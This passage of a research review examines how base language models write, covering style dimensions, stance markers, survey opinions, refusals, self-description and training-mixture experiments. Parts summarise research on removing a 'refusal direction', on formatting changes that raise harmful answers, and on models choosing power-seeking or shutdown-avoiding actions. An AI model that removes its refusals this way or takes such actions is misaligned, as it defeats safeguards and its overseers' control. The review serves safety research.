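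Adding up to three human examples to the prompt usually made little difference. It helped Llama 8B greatly with stories and news, but no model reached the human baseline. Rewording the instructions changed the distances but not the ranking of the models, although the researchers tested this only for conversation. They also trained a simple classifier to distinguish human from generated text using only the 67 features. It was right 88 per cent of the time across all registers together. Separate classifiers for each register were more accurate, ranging from 92 per cent for wikiHow guides to 99 per cent for conversation.

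These results don't show whether the extra participle clauses come from pretraining or post-training. Nieth and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning contributes. Apertus had about 4 million tuning examples, compared with over 10 million for Llama 3.3, and its output was closer to human text in every register except conversation. But the two models also differed in pretraining data and training methods, so this comparison is weak evidence. The prompts made each reply begin with "Certainly, here is my answer:", which puts the model in the role of an assistant before it starts the story or article.

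A researcher would need to change the framework's design to use it on a base model's unprompted samples, since these samples have no matching human texts. One way is to classify each sample by register and then compare it with human texts in that register. Comparing all the samples at once with random training documents would mix up how often the model writes in each register with how well it does so.

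### What can go wrong

The most common problem for base models is that some of their samples are short. Nieth and colleagues treat 400 tokens as the minimum for stable features, but discarding shorter samples can distort the register mixture, just as dropping repetitive ones can. Before choosing a minimum, it would be sensible to cut human texts of known register to several lengths and find the shortest at which the scores still distinguish the registers.

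A single short sample can change how pybiber, the program that Nieth and colleagues used, measures variety of vocabulary in every other text. The program normally uses a measure that depends little on text length. According to the documentation for its *biber* function, it switches to the plain ratio of different words to total words if any text in the corpus has fewer than 200 words. That ratio falls as texts get longer, so researchers need to confirm that the program used the same measure for the human and generated texts.

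A text's score also depends on which part of the document it comes from. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) found that the second parts of human texts scored an average of 1.5 points lower on Dimension 1 than the first parts. The opening of a generated text should therefore be compared with the openings of human texts.

A tagger will label words as nouns and verbs in any text, including Python code and website menus. According to pybiber's description, irregular spelling and punctuation can make the counts unreliable. The textbook case study accepts some tagging errors on the assumption that they are spread evenly across files. That assumption is reasonable for comparing two collections of edited prose, but not for comparing a base model's code and half-finished lists with news articles. Nieth and colleagues excluded stories with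 more than one punctuation mark for every five words, and a similar rule would exclude a lot of code. A researcher can also separate code and lists before scoring, report how many samples this removes, and check the tags by hand in a few dozen of the rest. Some features are hard to identify even in ordinary prose. R Documentation's *BNCbiber*, a table of feature rates for the British National Corpus, omits two of Biber's 67 features because automatic methods could not detect them accurately enough.

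The scales apply only to English. Some of the features, such as contractions and "do" in place of another verb, have no direct equivalent in many languages. A base model can start writing in any language it was trained on, so the samples should go through a language identifier first. Other languages need their own scales. For Czech, Milička and colleagues used eight dimensions based on 137 features.

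Most of Biber's written texts are also old, dating from the early 1960s, long before forums, blogs and product pages existed. To test whether the scales still work, a researcher can score recent human web pages whose register is known. If forum posts and product pages score almost the same on all six dimensions, the scales don't capture a difference that readers notice easily. A new factor analysis on modern web text would avoid this problem, but Berber Sardinha points out that the means would then have to come from the new corpus, and the scores would no longer be comparable with Biber's.

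An average can misrepresent the samples even when every individual score is correct. A model that wrote half its samples as personal letters and half as academic prose would average between 2 and 3 on Dimension 1, close to the score for general fiction, even though it wrote no fiction. Plotting the individual scores would show two separate groups.

An average can also hide a loss of variety within one register. To check for this, Nieth and colleagues added up the variances of the 67 standardised features. For human texts the total is about 67, because standardising gives each feature a variance of 1. In four of the five registers, the models tended to have lower totals, so their texts were more alike than people's, though Apertus and Llama 8B matched the human range in academic writing. In conversation, all the models varied more than people did. The check complements MMD, which responds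 to both shifts in the average and changes in variety but doesn't distinguish them.

### When a classifier works better

A register classifier is better for measuring how often a model writes in each register. With dimension scores, the researcher would first have to divide the scales into registers at arbitrary points. A classifier can also have categories for code, lists and song lyrics, which Biber's features describe poorly or not at all. If the same classifier has already labelled the training corpus, the researcher can compare the mix of registers in the samples with the mix in the corpus, category by category.

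Classifiers also work better on short samples, because they can use specific words and phrases. "Add to basket" is strong evidence of a shop page, but three words are far too few for a dimension score. But a few such phrases may be enough to determine the label even if the rest of the text reads like an encyclopedia. Classifiers trained on human web pages may also be less accurate on generated text, so labelling a few hundred samples by hand is a useful check.

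In most studies of base models, it is probably best to classify the samples first and score them second. The classifier might show that 10 per cent of the samples are forum posts, close to their share of the training documents. Scoring those posts against human ones could then reveal that they contain too many nouns and hardly any contractions, a difference that cannot be seen from the 10 per cent figure.

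## Finding out who the text speaks as

Grammatical scores can show that a sample resembles human forum posts, but a nervous beginner and a confident expert could write posts with similar scores. Researchers describe the author a text implies by counting words that express certainty, attitude and a relationship with the reader. They also give models opinion surveys, make requests that some speakers would refuse, and ask the models what they are. The problem with these more direct tests is that the wording of the prompt can determine which speaker the model answers as.

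### Measuring stance

Hyland (2005), in *Stance and engagement*, counted hedges, boosters (markers of certainty) and other markers of stance and engagement in 240 research articles from eight disciplines. The engagement markers include appeals to shared knowledge ("of course") and personal asides. Biber's study of stance styles has twelve categories, which divide certainty and doubt more finely than Hyland's, with separate counts for adverbs, verbs and adjectives. The study's six styles include "Faceless", "Emphatic Expression of Affect" and "Expository Expression of Doubt".

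Here are two invented continuations of the vague prompt "In the end,". One could be a buyer's forum post:

> In the end, I went with the cheaper one, and I think it might be better. Unfortunately, the handle came loose after a month. Has anyone else had this? Check the screws before you buy.

The other could come from a committee's report:

> In the end, the committee approved the cheaper design. Tests had shown that both models met the standard, although the results suggest that the handle may loosen with use. The supplier will replace defective units.

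Each continuation adds 32 words to the prompt. Hyland's categories give these counts:

| Marker | Buyer's post | Committee report |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 2 ("think", "might") | 2 ("suggest", "may") |
| Boosters | 0 | 1 ("shown") |
| Attitude markers | 1 ("unfortunately") | 0 |
| Self-mention | 2 ("I", twice) | 0 |
| Reader pronouns | 1 ("you") | 0 |
| Questions | 1 | 0 |
| Directives | 1 ("check") | 0 |

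The two texts hedge equally often, so counting hedges alone wouldn't distinguish them. They differ in how visible the writer and reader are. The buyer complains about a personal experience and talks to other buyers, whereas the report has neither an "I" nor a "you". The report still expresses someone's judgement through "suggest" and "may", so "Expository Expression of Doubt" would suit it better than "Faceless".

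A program that only counts matches would misclassify some uses of "think". Hyland (2023), in *Changing Times; Changing Texts*, groups the word with the boosters, because a sociologist who writes "I think it fails" is taking a firm position, but in the buyer's post "I think" softens the claim. Hyland's 2005 study searched for 320 items and checked every match in context.

Short samples contain too few markers to give reliable rates. Hyland's articles average 14.5 hedges per 1,000 words, so a 300-word sample with the same rate would contain only about four. It is better to combine many samples from one register before calculating rates. The human comparison texts also need to be close to the samples in subject and date. Philosophy articles have about ten times as many engagement markers as biology articles. Across four disciplines, Hyland found that self-mention rose by nearly half between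 1965 and 2015, while hedges, boosters and attitude markers fell by about a quarter. A base model that often wrote "we show" in its academic samples could simply have learned this from recent papers.

### Whose opinions a base model reproduces

Stance markers show how firmly an author holds an opinion but not what the opinion is. To find out whose opinions a model reproduces, researchers give it questions from a public survey and compare its answers with those of different groups of people. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an influential 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues found that base models matched the spread of human answers more closely than tuned models did. The 2023 study, like many later ones, used forced choice, in which the prompt lists lettered answers and the researcher reads off the probability the model gives to each letter.

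For base models, these probabilities depend heavily on how the question is laid out. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that larger base models often spread their answers almost evenly over the options, regardless of the question or how Americans had answered it. Such a model could seem to represent whichever group is most evenly divided, even if it had no information about that group's opinions.

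*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) compared how changes to a question's wording or option order and typing errors affect models' answers. Changing the order of the options shifted the answers more than ten times as much as typing errors did for Llama 2 7B, and about four times as much for the 13B model. Asking whether to forbid something, instead of whether to allow it, also shifted the 7B model's answers much more than typing errors did.

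One likely reason is that a base model continues the kind of document the prompt resembles. A question with lettered options looks like an exam, and the letter that follows in an exam comes from an answer key rather than anyone's opinion. Preferences for particular letters can then outweigh what the model has learned about people's views. Suppose a model prefers "yes" to "no" by 60 to 40 and option A to option B by 70 to 30, and the two preferences multiply. If "yes" is option A, its probability is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.12), or 78 per cent. If "yes" is option B, its probability falls to 39 per cent, which reverses the majority opinion. Averaging the two orders gives 58 per cent, close to the underlying 60. Shuffling the options therefore helps, but it can't recover an opinion if the model is only guessing a letter.

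Grief-Albert and colleagues had models answer survey questions in their own words instead of choosing a letter. They took 59 questions about economics from a 2019 Pew survey and wrote each one as part of an interview transcript, ending with the label "PARTICIPANT" so that the model would write the reply. They collected 100 replies to each question and used another model to match them to the survey's four options. Between 79 and 87 per cent of the base models' replies were usable. A person labelled a sample of the replies, and the matching model agreed with those labels 74 per cent of the time.

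They measured the error in two ways. Total variation distance (TVD) is the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the human results, which equals one minus the overlap that Luo and colleagues used for training mixtures. Wasserstein distance also counts how far the answers would have to move along the scale, so choosing "a little" when people chose "a lot" is a bigger error than choosing "somewhat". The table gives averages over replies with no group specified and replies for six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants.

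| Model | Base, TVD | Tuned, TVD | Base, Wasserstein | Tuned, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Even spread over the options | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The base models' answers were clearly closer to people's than the tuned models' were. But on total variation distance (TVD) they did hardly better than an even spread across the answers, which requires no knowledge of opinion. Their advantage on Wasserstein distance suggests that they usually put the answers in the right part of the scale without getting the exact shares right.

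The researchers specified a group by adding an earlier question to the transcript, with a reply such as "I am a Democrat." The base models reproduced the pattern of differences between groups fairly well, but at only about 70 per cent of their real size. The tuned models exaggerated the differences to about twice their real size. However, the tuned models were directly instructed to answer as a person with a given attribute, which may explain part of the exaggeration.

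These surveys are better evidence of which opinions a base model can reproduce than of which it expresses by default. Even when the prompt specifies no group, the transcript format leads the model to write as someone answering an interviewer's questions. The same economic question in a forum thread might produce quite different opinions.

### Refusals in base models

Base models refuse some harmful requests, though many researchers had assumed that models learn to do this only in post-training. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and their chat versions. On average, the base models refused 48 per cent and the chat models 90 per cent. Both groups refused only 3 per cent of harmless instructions.

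| Base model | Prompt format | Training data | Style of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | The chat version's own template | After ChatGPT's release | Often like the chat version |
| Gemma 2 9B | A slightly altered template, with "assistant" in place of "model" | After ChatGPT's release | Often like the chat version |
| LLaMA 1 7B | The plain labels "USER" and "ASSISTANT" | Web pages from before November 2022 | Short and blunt |

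LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful instructions, so the other two base models must also have averaged close to half.

The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry". They acknowledge that this probably misses refusals that begin differently. They also used greedy decoding, so the 48 per cent is the share of requests that were refused, not the probability that a sampled reply will be a refusal. Greedy decoding may produce refusals more often than random sampling would, because refusals tend to open with a few set phrases, whereas helpful replies can open in many ways. It favours templated exam questions for the same reason.

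The models may have learned these refusals from chatbot transcripts. This is plausible for Qwen and Gemma, which were trained after ChatGPT's release. Commenters on the study pointed out that the developers of Qwen 2, the next version, had included machine-written text and instruction data in pretraining, and that Gemma 2's developers had filtered out unsafe text. Some developers also deliberately teach base models to refuse. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web pages into training dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why.

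LLaMA 1 is harder to explain in this way, because its developers collected its web pages before ChatGPT existed. Pythia-12B is an even clearer case. In a follow-up test, it refused 13 per cent of the harmful instructions when the prompt had only the labels "User" and "Assistant". Its training corpus, the Pile, has 383 billion tokens, and *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) found no occurrence of "as an AI language model" in them. Ordinary writing does, however, contain many people who decline improper requests, including human assistants. One commenter suggested that a base model would probably write a "henchman" with fewer scruples than an "assistant".

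The prompt format may matter at least as much. All three prompts in the main study labelled the reply as an assistant's. When the follow-up test added an introduction describing a helpful and polite AI assistant, Pythia-12B's refusal rate rose from 13 to 100 per cent. Many of these replies claimed not to understand the request or be able to carry it out. There are no reported results for harmless requests with this introduction, so the model may have been refusing almost everything.

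The opening words of a reply have a similar effect. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) gave the Olmo 3 7B base model different openings to continue. An apology led it to refuse safe and unsafe requests alike, and made its internal states more similar to those produced by refusals in its training data. With another opening, changing only the punctuation and spacing raised the rate of harmful answers to unsafe requests from almost zero to about 40%.

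These explanations are compatible. In the mixture formula, the format changes p(z|c), the probability that the author is an assistant, while the training data determines p(u|c,z), what such an author would write. Format alone can't explain the results of the main study, because harmless requests had the same format and the models seldom refused them. Training data alone also can't explain why an introduction changes Pythia's behaviour so much.

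LLaMA 1 is mainly useful for distinguishing refusal itself from the chatbot style of refusal. Its refusals are blunt, while those of Vicuna, its chat version, are long and moralising. Kissane and colleagues also calculated the average difference between the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless instructions, which they call the refusal direction. Removing this direction almost eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models but had little effect on LLaMA 1. Post-training therefore seems to strengthen an existing mechanism in the newer models, while LLaMA 1's refusals may work differently. But LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes just repeats the instruction, so its age may not explain the difference. The evidence suggests that chatbot text is needed for the familiar style of refusal, but probably not for refusal itself.

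### How base models describe themselves

A human assistant can also refuse, so a refusal doesn't show that a model is writing as an AI. Šekrst tested this by giving models ten statements about inner life in five kinds of prompt: a plain question, a story about a chatbot, a quotation whose source the model had to identify, a report of someone else's question, and a question that began by telling the model it had no inner life. Šekrst collected 25 continuations for each combination of statement and prompt, or 1,250 for every saved version of a model.

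The small base model Pythia-410M described itself as an AI in only 62 of 42,500 continuations (0.15 per cent). Šekrst read all 62 and judged them accidental. Most continuations were in the voice of a human speaker, such as someone discussing meditation or answering a reporter.

The base version of OLMo 2 1B learned from a later corpus that did contain some chatbot transcripts. It wrote as an AI somewhat more often, with 765 cases across 32 saved versions, but 74 per cent of these came after the story about a chatbot. It wrote as an AI in about 7 per cent of the story's continuations, compared with 0.8 per cent after a plain question. It mentioned AI in the third person much more often than it wrote as one, in 29 per cent of all continuations.

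The same model's answers about consciousness also depended on the prompt. By the end of the main stage of pretraining, the share of continuations in which the speaker denied being conscious varied by 43 percentage points across the five kinds of prompt. After a plain question, the speaker claimed to be conscious in 30 per cent of the final base model's continuations and denied it in 41 per cent. In most of the answers the speaker isn't an AI, so these figures can't be read as a model's view of itself.

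Post-training raised the share of continuations in which an AI speaks in the first person from 1.8 per cent for the final base model to 33.8 per cent for the released chat model. Šekrst traces the increase to the instruction data, in which "as an AI language model" occurs about 2,660 times per billion tokens. The phrase occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in the corpus that Šekrst used as a stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining data.

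All the models in this experiment had 1.4 billion parameters or fewer, and larger or more recent base models could behave differently. Other researchers use openings that specify less about the speaker. *The Assistant Axis*, for example, gives base models phrases such as "My job is to" and sorts the completions by the kind of persona they suggest. This opening still implies a speaker with a job, so it makes a forum user less likely and a therapist or coach more likely.

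### Default and invited voices

A small cue can make a voice likely even if it is rare by default. Suppose an assistant is the author of one document in 1,000, and the label "Assistant" is 1,000 times as common in those documents as in all the others. By Bayes' rule, the label raises the probability of an assistant from 0.1 to about 50 per cent. If the model then refuses half of all harmful requests, that rate is good evidence of how it predicts assistants will respond, but almost no evidence of how often it writes as an assistant without the label.

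To distinguish a default voice from one elicited by the prompt, a researcher can start with an empty prompt or openings that suggest no speaker, and count how often each voice appears. The researcher can then add one cue at a time, such as a question, then a role label, then a description of the role. A voice is a default if it appears at about the same rate throughout, and elicited if it appears mainly after a particular cue. Replacing "Assistant" with "Librarian" or "Henchman" would show how much the refusal rate depends on the label, and testing harmless requests would show whether refusals depend on what is requested.

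Questionnaires need similar checks. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) presents each item in its original wording, as a paraphrase, and as a different statement about the same trait. An answer that stays the same across all three is less likely to depend on a particular phrase. But Šekrst points out that base models in the study could reply only with a number on the response scale, which hides who might be speaking.

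Comparisons between base and tuned models should use the same text for both. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by leaving out the chat template, so that differences come from the models' parameters and not from the format. In Šekrst's results, the released OLMo 2 chat model wrote as an AI in 33.8 per cent of continuations with the template and 5.2 per cent without it, compared with 1.8 per cent for the base model.

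In the small base models that Šekrst tested, the AI assistant's voice appeared almost only when the prompt elicited it. Olmo 3 Base would be useful to test next because the last stages of its pretraining included many assistant replies with no template to mark them.

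## Changing the training mixture to test what it causes

A resemblance between a base model's samples and its corpus doesn't show which part of the corpus produced which habit. Register varies with topic, date and author, and two models with different corpora usually also differ in size and training. To isolate one cause, researchers train copies of the same network on mixtures that differ in only one respect. Such experiments have shown that the register of the training text affects what a small model can do, and that text about AI systems affects which actions a model picks when it answers as an AI. Nobody appears to have published an experiment of this kind that measures voice.

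### What a match leaves open

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) sampled five models without a prompt. GPT-1 reached high levels of toxicity in fewer samples than GPT-2, perhaps because its corpus contained more toxic text. But GPT-1 was trained on novels and GPT-2 on web pages, so the comparison can't separate the effect of toxic text from the effect of register.

A correlation across many issues has the same weakness. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found 1.66 to 6.29 times as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents in the training sets of open models, and this skew correlates strongly with the positions that most of the base models take. The study covers three model families with separate corpora, so the skew isn't specific to one dataset, but a third factor could still explain the correlation. Suppose news reports supplied most of the left-leaning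 documents and also taught the models to answer policy questions as a newspaper would. Then even a large cut to left-leaning blogs would barely change the answers.

The contrast is starker in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025). GPT-1914, a 774-million-parameter model trained only on books published from 1880 to 1914, reproduced the style of that period much better than a present-day model. The training data surely explains some of the difference. But present-day models such as GPT-4o, which the study also used, are far larger and have been through post-training, which could have made them worse at imitating older prose.

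Matched training removes most of these differences by keeping the architecture, the number of training tokens and the other settings the same, and changing only the text. The remaining differences come from chance, through the random starting values and the order of the documents, and repeated runs can measure them. *LECAT* (2026) is an extreme example of controlling the data. Because real training documents are so varied, it trained a network with 68 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories, adding statements about two invented categories, "valins" and "pezzdens", at fixed intervals.

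Even a matched experiment tests only a swap, because with a fixed number of tokens, adding forum posts means removing other text, and the result depends on which text is removed. Registers also differ in topic, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) gave two existing models further training on partisan news and partisan social media. For RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, social media shifted the score for social values by an average of 1.60 and news by 0.64. For economic values, news had the larger effect, at 0.90 against 0.61. The study attributes this difference to topic, since news often reports on the economy, whereas people on social media argue more about social issues. Without that explanation, the difference would look like an effect of register.

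### One register at a time

Myntti and colleagues ran the most direct test of register so far. They trained 12 models on single categories of English web text from HPLT v2, five on combinations of categories, and one on the corpus's natural mixture. For comparison, they included a model trained on FineWeb, a widely used filtered corpus. Every model used the Llama architecture, had 1.71 billion parameters, and was trained on about 100 billion tokens. Wettig and colleagues ran a similar experiment by remixing formats, but they never trained on one format alone.

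The tests were nine multiple-choice benchmarks of general knowledge, science and common sense. One of them, MMLU, has 57 subjects. The usual scoring software treats each subject as a separate benchmark, so MMLU makes up 57 of the 65 scores in the software's average. Myntti and colleagues therefore also calculated an average that weights the nine benchmarks equally. The table gives both averages.

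| Training text | Nine benchmarks weighted equally | MMLU subjects counted separately |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, how-to, description, opinion | 47.5% | 33.2% |
| The same four plus narrative | 47.2% | 32.0% |
| Hybrid, how-to, description | 46.6% | 32.1% |
| FineWeb | 46.6% | 33.1% |
| The first four plus narrative, discussion and spoken | 46.5% | 32.5% |
| Hybrid of how-to and informational description | 46.5% | 31.5% |
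| The first four plus narrative and discussion | 46.4% | 32.5% |
| HPLT v2, natural mixture | 45.7% | 32.8% |
| Description of a thing or person | 45.2% | 33.0% |
| Opinion | 44.7% | 31.8% |
| How-to | 44.7% | 29.4% |
| Narrative | 44.1% | 29.7% |
| Informational description | 43.7% | 33.4% |
| Interactive discussion | 43.1% | 29.8% |
| Spoken | 42.2% | 30.4% |
| News | 41.8% | 30.5% |
| Informational persuasion | 39.3% | 27.7% |
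| Machine translation | 37.4% | 28.1% |
| Lyrical | 35.8% | 27.1% |

With equal weights, the natural mixture beat every main register, so variety helps. The only single category to beat it was the hybrid of how-to and informational description, which also beat both of its parent registers. Both parents did poorly on WinoGrande, which tests the ability to work out whom or what a pronoun refers to, but the hybrid did not. Pages that both explain and instruct may therefore contain something that a blend of separate explanatory and instructional pages lacks.

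Opinion came fourth, behind the hybrid, the natural mixture and description, which was surprising because filters aimed at educational text rarely favour reviews or opinion blogs. News did badly, scoring more than two points below narrative, the broader register that includes it. This suggests that the blogs and other stories in narrative contribute a good deal to that register's score.

Adding opinion to the combination of hybrid, how-to and description raised the average from 46.6 to 47.5 per cent. Two of the four combinations with opinion beat FineWeb, by 1.0 and 0.7 points. The other two, which also contained forum discussion, fell just short. These gaps are small for an experiment with one training run per mixture. Each addition also reduced the shares of the registers already in the mixture, so the drop after adding discussion could mean that forum posts lower scores, or only that they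 replaced better text.

The best register to train on varied by benchmark. The how-to model outperformed almost all the others on HellaSwag and on PIQA, which asks about handling physical objects, but it was among the worst on MMLU. The narrative model did well on SIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, yet barely beat guessing on the harder of two sets of science questions. A link between stories and social reasoning is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the largest rise in any model's SIQA score during training was about three points.

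The method of averaging affects the ranking more than any of this. If every MMLU subject counts separately, informational description rises from thirteenth place to first, and the natural mixture no longer beats every main register. MMLU is a poor basis for ranking models this small, because their scores on it averaged just under 30 per cent and guessing would give 25. But the reversal shows how much the judgement of which text is good for training depends on the benchmark.

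The experiment covers only English and small models. Rare registers had too little text, so the spoken model was trained on its data about three times and the lyrical model about five. Myntti and colleagues think this repetition matters little, because the lyrical model was already doing badly during its first pass through the data. They also point out that leaked benchmark questions could have ended up mostly in one register and raised the score of the model trained on it.

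None of the nine benchmarks measures voice, and Myntti and colleagues acknowledge that none would score a model higher for writing good lyrics. The single-register models would be of limited use for studying voice anyway, since a model trained only on lyrics will presumably write lyrics. Sampling from the models trained on combinations of registers is more promising, because it could show whether making opinion text a quarter of the training data makes a model's plain descriptions more opinionated.

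### Adding hostile forum posts

One matched experiment did score how the models wrote. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with the OLMo-1B architecture on a cleaned web corpus and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. They varied the 4chan share from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of five points. They kept the amount of clean text constant, so no other register lost tokens, but the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, using different random seeds.

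They then had the models continue 3,000 prompts from each of two collections, before and after post-training, and used an automatic tool to rate the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. Post-training methods include supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example replies, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to prefer the better of two replies.

| Model | Prompts | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
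|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Toxigen | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Base | RealToxicityPrompts | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Toxigen | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | RealToxicityPrompts | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| After DPO | Toxigen | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| After DPO | RealToxicityPrompts | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Adding 4chan text made the base models more toxic, but after post-training they were less toxic than the clean model. A researcher who had tested only the post-trained models would have concluded that 4chan text makes a model less toxic. Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the models represent toxicity. Simple classifiers recognised toxic passages slightly better from the internal activity of the model trained on 25 per cent 4chan text than from that of the clean model. A model that distinguishes toxic text more clearly may be easier to train not to produce it.

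This is good evidence that a change in the mixture can change the tone of a base model's output. It is weaker evidence about register, because 4chan posts differ from ordinary web pages in subject as well as form. An equal amount of friendly forum posts would have made a useful comparison. Both prompt collections also include text that makes a toxic continuation likely, so the scores don't measure how often the models would be abusive by default.

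### Giving the model a speaker to learn

Other experiments change who speaks in the training data. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder and colleagues inserted short comments by an invented speaker into about 10 per cent of the documents. Half of the annotated text came from documents a classifier flagged as harmful, and half from a random sample of benign ones. Another language model wrote the comments, following a "constitution" of 35 articles on topics such as honesty, autonomy and harm. Each comment is in the first person and responds to the part of the document before it. The comments average 53 tokens and make up only 0.55 per cent of the training tokens.

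The main models have 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. There are five versions:

- an ordinary model with no comments
- a model that learned nothing from the documents flagged as harmful
- a model that saw comments throughout pretraining
- a model that saw them only in a final stage
- a model that saw them in both

All five then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, with replies written in the voice of the invented speaker.

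Minder and colleagues tested the models before and after post-training. In one test, the model picks which of four actions fits the constitution, without seeing the constitution. Before post-training, the model with comments throughout scored 52.1 per cent and the ordinary model 49.3, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). Afterwards, they scored 66.7 and 55.2. The other test presents dilemmas in which at least one option is risky, such as deceiving someone. The model with comments chose the risky option less often than the ordinary model, by 2.8 percentage points before post-training and 18.2 after it. The question format changed between the two stages, so only the gaps between the models can be compared across stages.

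The training therefore seems to have prepared a difference that mostly appeared later. One possible reason is that a special marker preceded every comment. The base models received their questions as plain text, without the marker, so little in the prompt made the invented speaker likely. In terms of the mixture formula, pretraining may have taught the model what this speaker would say, p(u|c,z), while leaving the speaker improbable in an ordinary context. This can't be the whole explanation, because when the model with comments throughout also went through the final stage, its rate of risky choices fell from 67.1 to 56.9 per cent before any post-training.

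The invented speaker should also be nearly absent from the base models' default output. The training procedure never rewarded the model for predicting the marker, and it hid each comment from the rest of its document, so a model writing from an empty prompt would have learned to continue the document without comments. A cue can elicit the speaker, but we can learn little from the experiment about the voices a base model adopts unprompted.

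In a smaller experiment, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, Minder and colleagues replaced the first-person comments with third-person ones. After post-training, this model did about as well on the constitution test as the ordinary model, which scored 26 per cent, close to the 25 expected from guessing. The model trained on first-person comments scored 37 per cent. The comments may therefore help more when a speaker states the values as their own. But the post-training replies were also in the first person, so the first-person comments may have helped simply because they matched.

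In the main models, the advantage on the risk dilemmas largely depended on that match. It mostly disappeared when Minder and colleagues kept the same user prompts but used the replies from the original datasets. Model size also mattered, since the advantage was only 2.2 points at the smaller scale even with matching replies. They trained one model per version at each scale, so their confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs.

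### Changing how AI systems are portrayed

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied what the training data contained about AI rather than who was speaking. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first had ordinary data. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI using a list of blocked terms, which affected 9.3 per cent of the main pretraining data. The other two had the ordinary data plus about 1 per cent machine-written documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

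The test had 4,174 questions, each offering one acceptable action and one that would help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or do something similar. The prompt told the model it was an AI assistant. The machine-written documents covered situations from the 2,671 questions based on articles. The other 1,503 questions were based on textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad action.

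| Pretraining data | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The most informative comparison is between the last two rows. Both models were trained on the same amount of machine-written text in similar registers, including news articles, lectures, research papers and science fiction. The main difference was how the AI behaved in that text. The models' scores differed by 42 points on the article questions and 34 on the textbook questions. The textbook result makes it unlikely that the models had only memorised answers. However, the same language model wrote both sets of questions and may have given the good options a recognisable style.

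Tice and colleagues also measured the effect after all four models had received the same post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model whose training data included text about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The model whose data included text about badly behaved AI now did better than the ordinary one. This resembles the reversal in the 4chan experiment, and Tice and colleagues suggest that the cause may be similar.

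The two persona experiments gave different results on timing. Tice's group got most of the benefit by adding documents only in the last 1 per cent of base training, but Minder's group found that adding comments only at the end didn't improve choices on the risk dilemmas. This may be because the documents in Tice's experiment were about AIs in dilemmas and so closely resembled the test, even its textbook questions. The comments in Minder's were about ordinary web pages, so the model had to apply their values in a new setting. The models also differed in size and post-training, and neither group repeated its main runs with new random seeds.

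The work on AI portrayals changed what the documents said but kept their registers much the same. A test of voice would instead vary the registers while keeping the content fixed.

### What a decisive test of voice would look like

A researcher could start from a fixed list of topics and facts and present each fact as an encyclopedia entry, a forum reply and an advertisement, like the three passages about wool. The researcher would then build several mixtures that cover every topic equally but contain, say, 10, 20 or 40 per cent forum replies, with the other two registers shrinking in proportion. A second series that raises advertising instead would show whether a change came from the added register or the displaced ones. If all passages were the same length, each register's share of tokens would equal its share of documents.

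The obvious way to produce such passages is to have a model rewrite existing text, but the model adds its own voice. Niklaus and colleagues came closest to holding content fixed when they compared formats for rewritten web pages. When Gemma 3 1B did the rewriting, tables scored 14.8 on their twelve-benchmark average, lists of frequently asked questions 14.5 and tutorials 14.3. When SmolLM2 wrote the tutorials, the score was 15.9, a bigger difference than any between the three formats. A test of voice would need several rewriting models or, better, texts that people wrote on the same topics.

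After training, each model would write 5,000 or more samples from an empty prompt at temperature 1, with no tokens removed. A register classifier would give the forum share of the samples, y, to compare with the forum share of the training documents, x:

y = a + bx

If a is 0 and b is 1, the model reproduces its training mixture. If b is 1.5, raising forum text from 10 to 20 per cent of the training mixture adds 15 percentage points to its share of the output, so the model exaggerates the change. With that many samples, sampling noise would be minor. Differences between training runs could be larger, so at least three runs per mixture would be sensible.

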